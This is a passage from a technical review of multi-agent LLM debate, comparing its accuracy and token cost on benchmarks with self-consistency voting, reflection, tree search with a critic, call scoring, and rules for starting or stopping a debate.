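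Their "decentralized" design is the closest to debate. Three agents work on the task for three rounds. In each round, every agent takes up to three steps, including tool calls, and then the agents exchange messages. Unlike in Li and colleagues' protocol, the agents can bring new evidence to each round, and they settle the result among themselves without a judge. In the "independent" design, several agents work on the task without communicating, and the program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

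| Benchmark | Tools | One agent | Debate | Relative change with debate | Relative change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 5 | 34.9% | 60.9% | +74.5% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information) | 3 | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 7 | 52.2% | 49.4% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
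| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4% | 32.2% | −6.5% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | 33.2% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +9.2% on BrowseComp-Plus means about three more correct answers per hundred questions. Across all configurations, debate succeeded 47.7% of the time on average, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. Debate had a large effect only on Finance Agent and PlanCraft.

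On Finance Agent, independent agents achieved most of debate's gain, so much of it probably came from searching more sources. Financial research divides easily into parts, such as company filings and news, and one agent's findings remain useful to the others. Debate did better than independent agents on five of the six benchmarks, which suggests that reading one another's work helped. But the independent agents' outputs were joined without being compared, which is a poor way to use several agents, so they are a weak control for debate.

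PlanCraft is different because each action depends on the state left by the previous one. All four multi-agent designs scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Kim and colleagues give the example of crafting a diorite wall, which a single agent does in three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. This example explains the coordinator's losses better than debate's, because debaters don't divide the task this way.

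The designs probably did not have the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues report matching the total number of tokens, but their settings allow a single agent ten steps and the three debaters 27 in total. In practice, debate averaged 26.1 turns and a single agent 7.2. If debate did have more computation, its losses are worse than they appear and its small gains are less impressive.

### Why debate helps on some tasks and not others

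Kim and colleagues offer three explanations for the losses. Dividing a fixed budget among several agents leaves each with too little for complicated tool use. Coordination overhead grows with the number of tools. And once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, additional agents have little left to improve.

These explanations fit the average results for debate poorly. Debate improved the score on Workbench, which has the most tools and the highest single-agent score, and slightly lowered it on Terminal-Bench, which has the fewest tools and a low single-agent score. The divided budget is also a questionable explanation, because each debater could take nine steps, almost as many as the single agent. Having to stop and exchange messages after every three steps may do more harm on a task like PlanCraft.

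The statistical evidence comes from a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate. It has 19 predictors, and the terms that matter most here are

$$0.040\,n + 0.250\,b - 0.236\,bn - 0.096\,et.$$

Here *n* is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale, *b* is the single agent's success rate, *e* is efficiency (the success rate divided by the relative number of turns) and *t* is the number of tools. Kim and colleagues standardise these quantities, so a value of 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

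According to the formula, extra agents help when 0.040 − 0.236*b* is positive, which means *b* is below 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold into a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 is exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The paper treats the last term as evidence that teams do worse when there are many tools, but the term's negative coefficient suggests the opposite. It means that high efficiency counts against a design when there are many tools, and the single agent is the most efficient design. This doesn't prove that teams are better with many tools, because other terms also change with the design. But it fits the Workbench result better than the published interpretation does.

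The regression also explains only about 37% of the variation among configurations held out of the fitting (cross-validated *R*² = 0.373). A simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing. Each of the six benchmarks has a different number of tools, so the effect of having more tools is hard to separate from the other differences between them.

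When Kim and colleagues account for correlation between results from the same benchmark, the *p*-value rises from 0.002 to 0.205 for the tool term and from 0.004 to 0.105 for the term behind the 45% threshold. They say the threshold still holds, but the term that remains significant is 0.250*b*, which shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well.

The results for individual models give the threshold some support. Across SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a single agent solved at least 45% of the tasks in nine cases. Debate lowered the score in seven of them, and the average fell from 63.9% to 53.3%. In the nine cases below 45%, debate raised the score in five and lowered it in two, and the average rose from 22.8% to 28.3%. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because each score comes from only 20 tasks. A model that scored high by luck when working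 alone will tend to score lower the next time, with or without debate, and one that scored low by bad luck will tend to score higher.

The regression is more useful for choosing among designs on familiar benchmarks, where it correctly identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that a hybrid of central coordination and peer messages would be best, but the hybrid was best for none of them. Debate scored higher than a single agent with all three models, with 48% versus 45% for GPT-5.2, 50% versus 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40% versus 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. Debate can therefore still help better models, at least in finding information.

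### Letting disagreement choose the tools

Disagreements between debaters can also guide which tool to run next. *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about images. Three models that can read images each answer the question and explain their reasoning. A fourth model looks for where they disagree and picks tools that could settle the disagreement. In one example, the debaters describe the colours and markings of some aeroplanes differently, so the fourth model calls a tool that identifies such attributes.

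Another model then compares each debater's answer with the tool results. If $s_{ij}$ is 1 when debater *i* agrees with tool result *j* and 0 otherwise, the debater's agreement score over *m* results is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_{ij}.$$

The debaters read the tool results and these scores, discuss the question once more and revise their answers. A final model chooses among them.

| Method | A-OKVQA (everyday knowledge) | MMMU (college subjects) | NaturalBench (visual details) |
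|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, vote over five answers | 64.6 | 60.8 | 80.1 |
| Debate with a judge, three different models | 65.5 | 63.1 | 81.3 |
| DART, the same three models | 68.9 | 65.5 | 82.5 |

DART beat ordinary debate by 1.2 to 3.4 points. On questions about medical scans, ordinary debate scored 2.7 points below the best single model, while DART, with a medical model among its tools, scored slightly above it. The comparison with ordinary debate doesn't separate the benefit of choosing tools by disagreement from the benefit of having tools at all. Some of the tools are themselves capable models, so DART can draw on more knowledge than the three debaters have.

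Sivakumaran and colleagues instruct the debaters to trust a tool when its result contradicts them, because specialised tools are usually better at visual perception than general models. However, a wrong tool result could mislead the whole group.

This approach would suit the flood task. Only debater 3 proposes masking the clouds, so the program could run `mask_clouds` and show the debaters how much of the later image it removes, rather than have them argue about it. The call takes little compute and changes nothing outside the program. If all three debaters had left out cloud masking, though, no disagreement would prompt the call.

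## Debate against other uses of the same compute

Li and colleagues didn't compare their debate with other ways of using ten model calls. Other studies usually compare debate with *self-consistency*, which samples several answers independently from one model and picks the most common one.

### What a debate costs

With *M* debaters and *R* critique rounds, a debate makes *M*(*R* + 1) + 1 calls, including the judge's. Suppose every call carries a catalogue of *T* tokens and every answer is *L* tokens long. In critique round *r*, each debater reads *Mr* earlier answers, and at the end the judge reads all *M*(*R* + 1) of them. The total input is about

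$$\bigl(M(R+1)+1\bigr)T + M^2L\,\frac{R(R+1)}{2} + M(R+1)L.$$

For three debaters, two critique rounds, a catalogue of 10,000 tokens and answers of 300 tokens, this gives 100,000 + 8,100 + 2,700 = 110,800 tokens. Ninety per cent of that comes from sending the same catalogue ten times. The output is about 2,700 tokens plus the final list.

Larger debates use more input tokens. A debate with five debaters and four critique rounds takes 26 calls and 342,500 input tokens, 82,500 of which are earlier answers.

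Prompt caching raises earlier answers' share of the input cost. A provider can store its processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when later calls begin with the same text. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the ten copies of the catalogue cost as much as 19,000 ordinary tokens, and the whole input as much as 29,800. Earlier answers then account for 36% of the input cost instead of 10%. To get the discount, the program has to put the catalogue before anything that differs between calls.

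### Other ways to spend ten calls

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | What determines the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 10 | 110,800 | A judge that reads nine answers from three rounds |
| Self-consistency with ten plans | 10 | 100,000 | A vote |
| Nine independent plans and a judge | 10 | 102,700 | A judge that reads nine independent answers |
| One longer reasoning run | 1 | 10,000 | The model's own reasoning |
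| Search with a critic, five proposals | 10 | About 100,000 | The critic's scores |

The closest control for Li and colleagues' debate would be nine independent plans and a judge. The judge would still read nine answers, so this control would save only the 8,100 tokens that debaters spend reading one another. The debate uses 8% more compute than this control without caching and 37% more with it. Adding a tenth plan would bring the control to 113,000 tokens, slightly more than the debate.

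The longer reasoning run leaves most of the budget unspent. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the money saved on input would pay for about 20,000 more reasoning tokens.

Extra drafts help a judge that recognises a good step, but they can make a majority vote worse. Suppose each draft of the flood plan independently includes `mask_clouds` with probability 0.4. With nine drafts, at least one includes it 99% of the time, but a majority does so only 27% of the time, down from 35% with three drafts.

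### Debate against voting

Doubts about debate's advantage go back to its first year. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency and was harder to tune. But adjusting how readily the agents agreed improved debate a lot, and in some cases it then beat every other method they tried.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of five debate methods on four models and nine benchmarks. Each debate made about six calls per question, while chain-of-thought makes one. No debate method significantly beat chain-of-thought in more than 20% of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. On the seven benchmarks where voting is possible, GPT-4o-mini averaged 74.0% when asked directly, 77.7% with Du and colleagues' debate method, 79.0% with chain-of-thought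 and 80.4% with self-consistency.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues slightly overstate debate's losses to chain-of-thought. They write that Du and colleagues' method lost on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but in their results table it is ahead on both sets of maths problems and level on MMLU-Pro. They also kept each debate method's published prompts, so some of the difference may come from how the prompts elicit reasoning.

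*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by taking a vote on the opening answers of the same kind of team. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks with five agents.

| Method | Answers per question | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the opening answers | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
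| Debate, two rounds | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate scored lower than voting despite using at least three times as many answers. For Qwen, the whole gap comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, debate still scored about 2.5 points below voting when arithmetic was excluded.

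Choi and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which one central agent reads the others' answers and writes an updated answer each round. With both models, it did worse than a single agent. This suggests that judges that write a new answer may also do poorly, although the models were small and the questions had short answers.

Three studies from 2026 compare debate with other methods at equal budgets. One of them, *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, had three small models debate for three rounds, producing nine answers, as in Li and colleagues' setup. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on grade-school maths, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent samples. Debate and voting generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents kept rereading the discussion.

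*Think More or Read More?* (2026) holds total tokens fixed, so each peer answer an agent reads leaves less room for its own reasoning. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with tight budgets and nearly disappeared with a loose one. Reading peer answers may therefore matter less in debates about tool plans, because sending the tool catalogue uses much more of the budget unless the provider caches it.

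*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) is a little more favourable to debate. Under the same compute limit, debate slightly outperformed voting on average, but losses on some questions cancelled most of the gains on others.

One set of results clearly favours debate. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) found that a three-agent debate beat a vote over five chain-of-thought answers on all six benchmarks, by 0.6 to 4.6 points, with similar or lower token use. However, the default temperature was 0, and if the vote used it too, the five answers would have been nearly identical. The experiments also limited responses to 512 tokens, which may have cut some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions short. It solved only 71.3% of grade-school maths problems with chain-of-thought, compared with 93.6% for GPT-4o-mini in Zhang, Cui and colleagues' experiments.

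### Revising or reasoning for longer

A single agent can also criticise its own work. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind GeoPlan-bench) compared this with two kinds of debate on Pangu-7B, a small Huawei model. In *reflection*, the model answers, criticises its answer and revises it once. In *interactive debate*, several agents revise after reading one another's answers, and an aggregator picks the most common answer. *Adversarial debate* has two opposing sides and a judge. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the model's reasoning mode off.

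| Method | GSM-Hard (maths) | ARC-Challenge (science) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 61.7 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
| Plan, then execute | 63.4 | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| Reflection | 67.8 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
| Interactive debate | 62.1 | 90.3 | 85.4 |
| Adversarial debate | 48.4 | 82.5 | 78.7 |

Reflection beat both debate methods on every task. On the science questions, it also used far fewer tokens than debate, which sometimes took about 70,000 tokens for one question. The study has no self-consistency baseline, so we can't tell whether reflection would also beat a majority vote. With the reasoning mode on, the model solved 90.0% of the science questions alone and 91.6% with interactive debate.

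Reflection may work best when limited to a few rounds. In *Think More or Read More?*, accuracy fell faster with additional rounds for an agent that repeatedly revised its own draft than for debate, because the agent spent compute rereading its work each round without the benefit of a vote.

*The Cost of Consensus* tested a longer reasoning run by giving one agent ten times the usual output limit and telling it to try several approaches and check its work. On hard MMLU questions, this beat debate with all three small models: 66.7% against 60.7% for Qwen, 70.0% against 62.0% for Ministral, and 46.7% against 45.0% for Llama. The longer run used 619 to 1,536 tokens per question, while debate used more than 17,000. On hard maths, debate did much better than the longer run for Qwen, 58.8% against 43.5%, and the two methods were within two points of each other for the other models. The models always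 stopped long before the limit, so the maths result doesn't show what a single run could do with debate's full budget. The prompt also differed from the standard one, and its advice to check the work may account for some of the gain.

### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why discussion might add nothing to a vote. In their model, an agent has a positive weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After reading its peers' answers, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each peer that gave that answer.

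Let *A* be the sum of an agent's weights and *p* its belief in the right answer, meaning that answer's share of the weights. If the agent reads *n* answers and *c* of them are right, its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{Ap + c}{A + n}.$$

Suppose all the agents start with the same weights and read the same answers. Each answer is right with probability *p*, so the expected value of *c* is *np*, and

$$E[p'] = \frac{Ap + np}{A + n} = p.$$

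A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can move agents towards or away from the right answer, but on average their belief in that answer stays where it started, however many rounds they hold.

For example, suppose a debater has a weight of 4 for including `mask_clouds` and 6 for leaving it out, and reads three plans by copies of itself. The probability it assigns to the step belonging in the plan rises from 0.40 to 0.54 if all three include it, and falls to 0.31 if none does. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, is exactly 0.40.

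By contrast, if five independent agents each pick the right one of two answers with probability 0.6, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, provided the right answer is the most likely one. In this example, their bound requires more than 50 agents, so it doesn't cover a team of five, but they also give a version for small teams. The result doesn't apply to a model that usually forgets to mask the clouds, because the right answer isn't its most likely one.

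### What better criticism changes

The martingale result assumes that agents only count answers. In the model, a plan that includes `mask_clouds` has the same effect whether or not its author points out that `segment_water` requires a masked image. Tool results can't affect the agents' beliefs either.

Suppose instead that a plan with a good reason for masking the clouds adds 3 to the debater's weight, while a plan without masking still adds 1. If the three plans are independent, the expected belief rises from 0.40 to 0.48 in one round. A convincing but wrong reason would lower it in the same way. Better criticism therefore helps if debaters tend to find the reasons for right answers stronger. Choi and colleagues agree that the balance between right and wrong answers can shift, and they improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than misleading ones.

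The incentives in the prompt may affect the quality of the agents' reasons. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents assigned to opposing sides write misleading messages in order to win, while agents told to seek consensus drop useful disagreements too early. Their alternative, ColMAD, rewards agents for informative and truthful messages. It consistently beat earlier debate protocols on tasks such as finding errors, which are more like criticizing a plan than exam questions are.

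Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate beats a majority vote under different assumptions. Their agents treat each response as evidence about the right way to understand the task, so one well-reasoned response can outweigh several poor ones. The proof requires at least one opening response to be based on the right understanding. It also assumes that responses are independent once the understanding is fixed, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

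Their experiments support the theorem only partly. Seven copies of a model judged other models' answers or solved reasoning problems. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in 6 and tied in one. Its largest gain was about 4 points, but with Llama 3.1 8B on one set of reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 81.8% with the vote to 74.0% with debate. Debate ran for up to ten rounds, while the vote used only seven answers, so debate's wins don't show that it is a better use of the same compute.

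Debate can correct more answers than it makes wrong and still do no better than voting. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, whereas the martingale model predicts that these changes balance on average. Nine independent votes did just as well as debate, because voting also corrects mistakes.

### Short answers and tool plans

Nearly all of these comparisons use multiple-choice questions or problems with a single number as the answer. Self-consistency works best on such tasks because matching answers are easy to count, whereas correct tool sequences often differ from one another. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers mostly settle debates by voting, and that they chose voting by convention instead of comparing it with other methods.

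Programming is a closer comparison to tool use. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so Zhang, Cui and colleagues could not apply self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over sampled answers. On HumanEval, a debate system called AgentVerse, which chooses its agents' roles for each task and ends with a judge, raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 78.1% with chain-of-thought to 85.6%. The other four debate methods scored below chain-of-thought, and all five did on a second programming benchmark, so debate usually lost even without voting as a competitor.

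Debate on tool plans still needs to be compared with having a judge read independent drafts. None of the studies above tested that method on tool plans, though a similar one worked well on Lee and colleagues' research tasks.

### Scoring the next call

An agent can compare a few possible next calls and use a trained model to pick one, instead of discussing a plan. *Choosing Before Acting* calls this comparative value estimation. The agent proposes three calls at each step. A scoring model estimates the probability that the task will succeed after each call, $V(s,a) = P(\text{success} \mid s,a)$, where *s* is the history so far and *a* is the proposed call. The model multiplies this probability by its confidence in the estimate, and the program runs the call with the highest product. For example, after the download in the flood task, the agent might compare `correct_geometry`, `segment_water`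 and `web_search`.

The scoring model learns from pairs of tool calls that an agent could make in the same situation. Some pairs come from logs of real runs, and their target is the share of runs that later succeeded. Others come from a simulator based on how often one tool follows another, and from a language model that predicts how the task would continue after each call. The scoring model is trained to estimate the value of each call and the difference between the two.

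A vote among copies of one model can fail here because repeated samples would mostly repeat the agent's preferred call. In the logs, that call had led to success less often than an alternative at 49% of the points where alternatives could be compared. The scoring model, by contrast, has information about what happened afterwards.

Across three benchmarks and two small models, the method completed an average of 49.7% of tasks, 9.9 percentage points more than the best competing method in each setting. The average fell to 42.8% when the agent proposed only one call per step, which left the scorer nothing to compare. These success rates are generous because GPT-4o graded the runs and partly completed tasks counted as successes.

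The budgets were only partly comparable. All the methods had the same tools and maximum number of steps, and those that compare candidates could generate the same number of them. ReAct doesn't compare candidates and followed a single line of calls. Building and training the scoring model took additional compute. The comparison didn't include debate, which would use a lot of compute in this setting. Tasks on the longest benchmark took about 13.5 tool calls each. Three proposals per step would make about 40 proposals per task, while a ten-call debate before every step would take about 135 model calls.

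### Tree search with a critic

Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, in *SPIRAL*, give a single model three roles in a search over possible plans. A *planner* proposes the next tool call, a *simulator* predicts what the tool would return, and a *critic* scores the step. The program stores the partial plans as a tree, so it can abandon a bad branch and return to an earlier one. To decide which branch *i* to extend, it uses

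$$\frac{v_i}{c_i} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln c_p}{c_i}},$$

where $v_i$ is the branch's total reward, $c_i$ the number of visits to it, $c_p$ the number of visits to its parent and *C* a constant. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. Half of each step's reward comes from the critic and half from a basic check that the call is valid. The search runs for 50 iterations.

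The comparison with self-consistency is especially useful because the tasks involve planning tool use. They come from two TaskBench sets, one with everyday services as the tools and the other with AI models from Hugging Face. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Everyday, one plan | Everyday, five plans | Everyday, SPIRAL | Hugging Face, one plan | Hugging Face, five plans | Hugging Face, SPIRAL |
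|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 66.6 | 68.8 | 91.2 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.9 | 94.4 | 98.4 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.0 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 93.0 |
| Phi 4 14B | 85.7 | 86.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.7 | 89.5 | 97.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 97.1 |

Self-consistency with five plans scored only 1.2 points higher on average than a single plan, while SPIRAL scored about 11 points higher than self-consistency. This suggests that the strong results for voting on short answers don't carry over to tool plans. One of SPIRAL's figures looks wrong, since Qwen's 97.1% on Hugging Face is lower than its scores on both the simple tasks (97.7%) and the complex ones (98.5%).

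SPIRAL made more calls than self-consistency and was slower, but it used fewer tokens in total, even when self-consistency sampled only three plans. Which method had the larger budget therefore depends on whether one counts calls, time or tokens. The token saving may disappear with a large tool catalogue. Fifty iterations with three roles could take 150 calls, and if each call included a 10,000-token catalogue, the input would reach 1.5 million tokens, more than 13 times as many as the worked debate used.

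The simulator and the critic both seem necessary. With Llama 3.3 on the Hugging Face tasks, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 69.5% without the simulator and to 89.1% when every step received the same reward instead of the critic's score, both below the 92.5% for a single plan. ReAct's imagined results were a weakness on GeoPlan-bench, where nothing checked them, but here a critic scores each step and the search can backtrack.

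The paper's main comparison with other search methods, in which its method scored 83.6% and the next best scored 67.4%, is less realistic. Each method attempted only the tasks where a single chain-of-thought plan had failed, and the tasks where that plan had succeeded also counted towards its score. A deployed agent wouldn't know which plans had failed. Like *Choosing Before Acting*, the paper doesn't compare its method with debate.

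### When to start a debate

Many tasks don't need a debate, so a program can save compute by holding one only when it is likely to help. In Fan and colleagues' system, iMAD, one agent first answers the question, argues for a plausible alternative and states its confidence in each. The program extracts 41 features from this text, including hedging words, contrasts and readability. A small neural network uses them to estimate a score, which is higher when a debate seems unnecessary, either because the answer is right or because debate couldn't fix it. The program starts a debate if the score is below 0.7.

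The table compares iMAD with holding the same debate on every question. The last three sets of questions involve images.

| Questions | Accuracy, no debate | Accuracy, always debate | Accuracy, iMAD | Questions debated | Tokens saved by iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 13.5% | 68% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 70% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 21.9% | 70% |
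| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 4.4% | 67% |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 7.2% | 60% |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 57% |

Fan and colleagues report that iMAD saves up to 92% of compute, but this is relative to a much more compute-intensive form of debate. Skipping some debates can also raise accuracy, because debate can change right answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, debating every question corrected 19.1% of the answers and made 14.0% wrong that had been right. Debating only the questions selected by iMAD corrected 16.2% and made 2.7% wrong.

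The network was trained on two other sets of questions, so it doesn't need labelled examples from each new test. Tool plans are less like its training data, and a version for them would need many plans labelled right or wrong. *Statistical Scouting* reports less promising results for signals that take little compute. Its method used three sampled answers to decide whether to debate, and could identify questions where debate was safe but not those where it was useful.

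A simple rule for tool plans would be to write the three opening drafts and debate only if they differ. In the worked example, the drafts take 30,000 input tokens and the rest of the debate takes 80,800. If 30% of tasks led to a debate, the average would be about 54,000 tokens, roughly half of what always debating would use. The rule would miss any step that all three drafts omit.

### When to stop

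Once a debate has started, the program can end it when further rounds no longer change much. Hu and colleagues track how many of their seven agents are right on each question. After every round, they fit a smooth distribution to these counts across the whole set of questions and measure the largest gap between its cumulative form $F^t$ and the one from the round before:

$$D_t = \max_{\psi}\,\bigl|F^t(\psi) - F^{t-1}(\psi)\bigr|,$$

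where $\psi$ is an agent's rate of right answers. The debate stops when $D_t$ has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

This rule stopped the debates after two to eight rounds, about five on average, instead of ten. Accuracy was never more than 1.03 points below that of the full debate, and the loss was usually less than half a point. But the rule needs the answer key to count how many agents are right, so it can't be used to stop a debate on a new task. It is more useful for choosing a fixed number of rounds in advance, based on a set of test questions.

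Stable answers can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues found that on one benchmark, the seven agents in most groups were either all correct or all wrong after two rounds.

Li and colleagues' debate has only two critique rounds, so stopping early can save at most one. Ending after the first would take seven calls and 74,500 tokens, a third less than the full debate. Most of the corrections in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* came in the first exchange, which supports stopping there. However, Li and colleagues' debaters can respond to criticism of their own plans only in the second round.

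Ordinary code could instead compare the lists after each round and stop when all three are identical. In the version of the flood debate where the corrections disappear, this rule would end the debate after one round, with a plan that leaves out cloud masking. The code could reduce that risk by first checking that each tool's required input is available and allowing another round if any input is missing.
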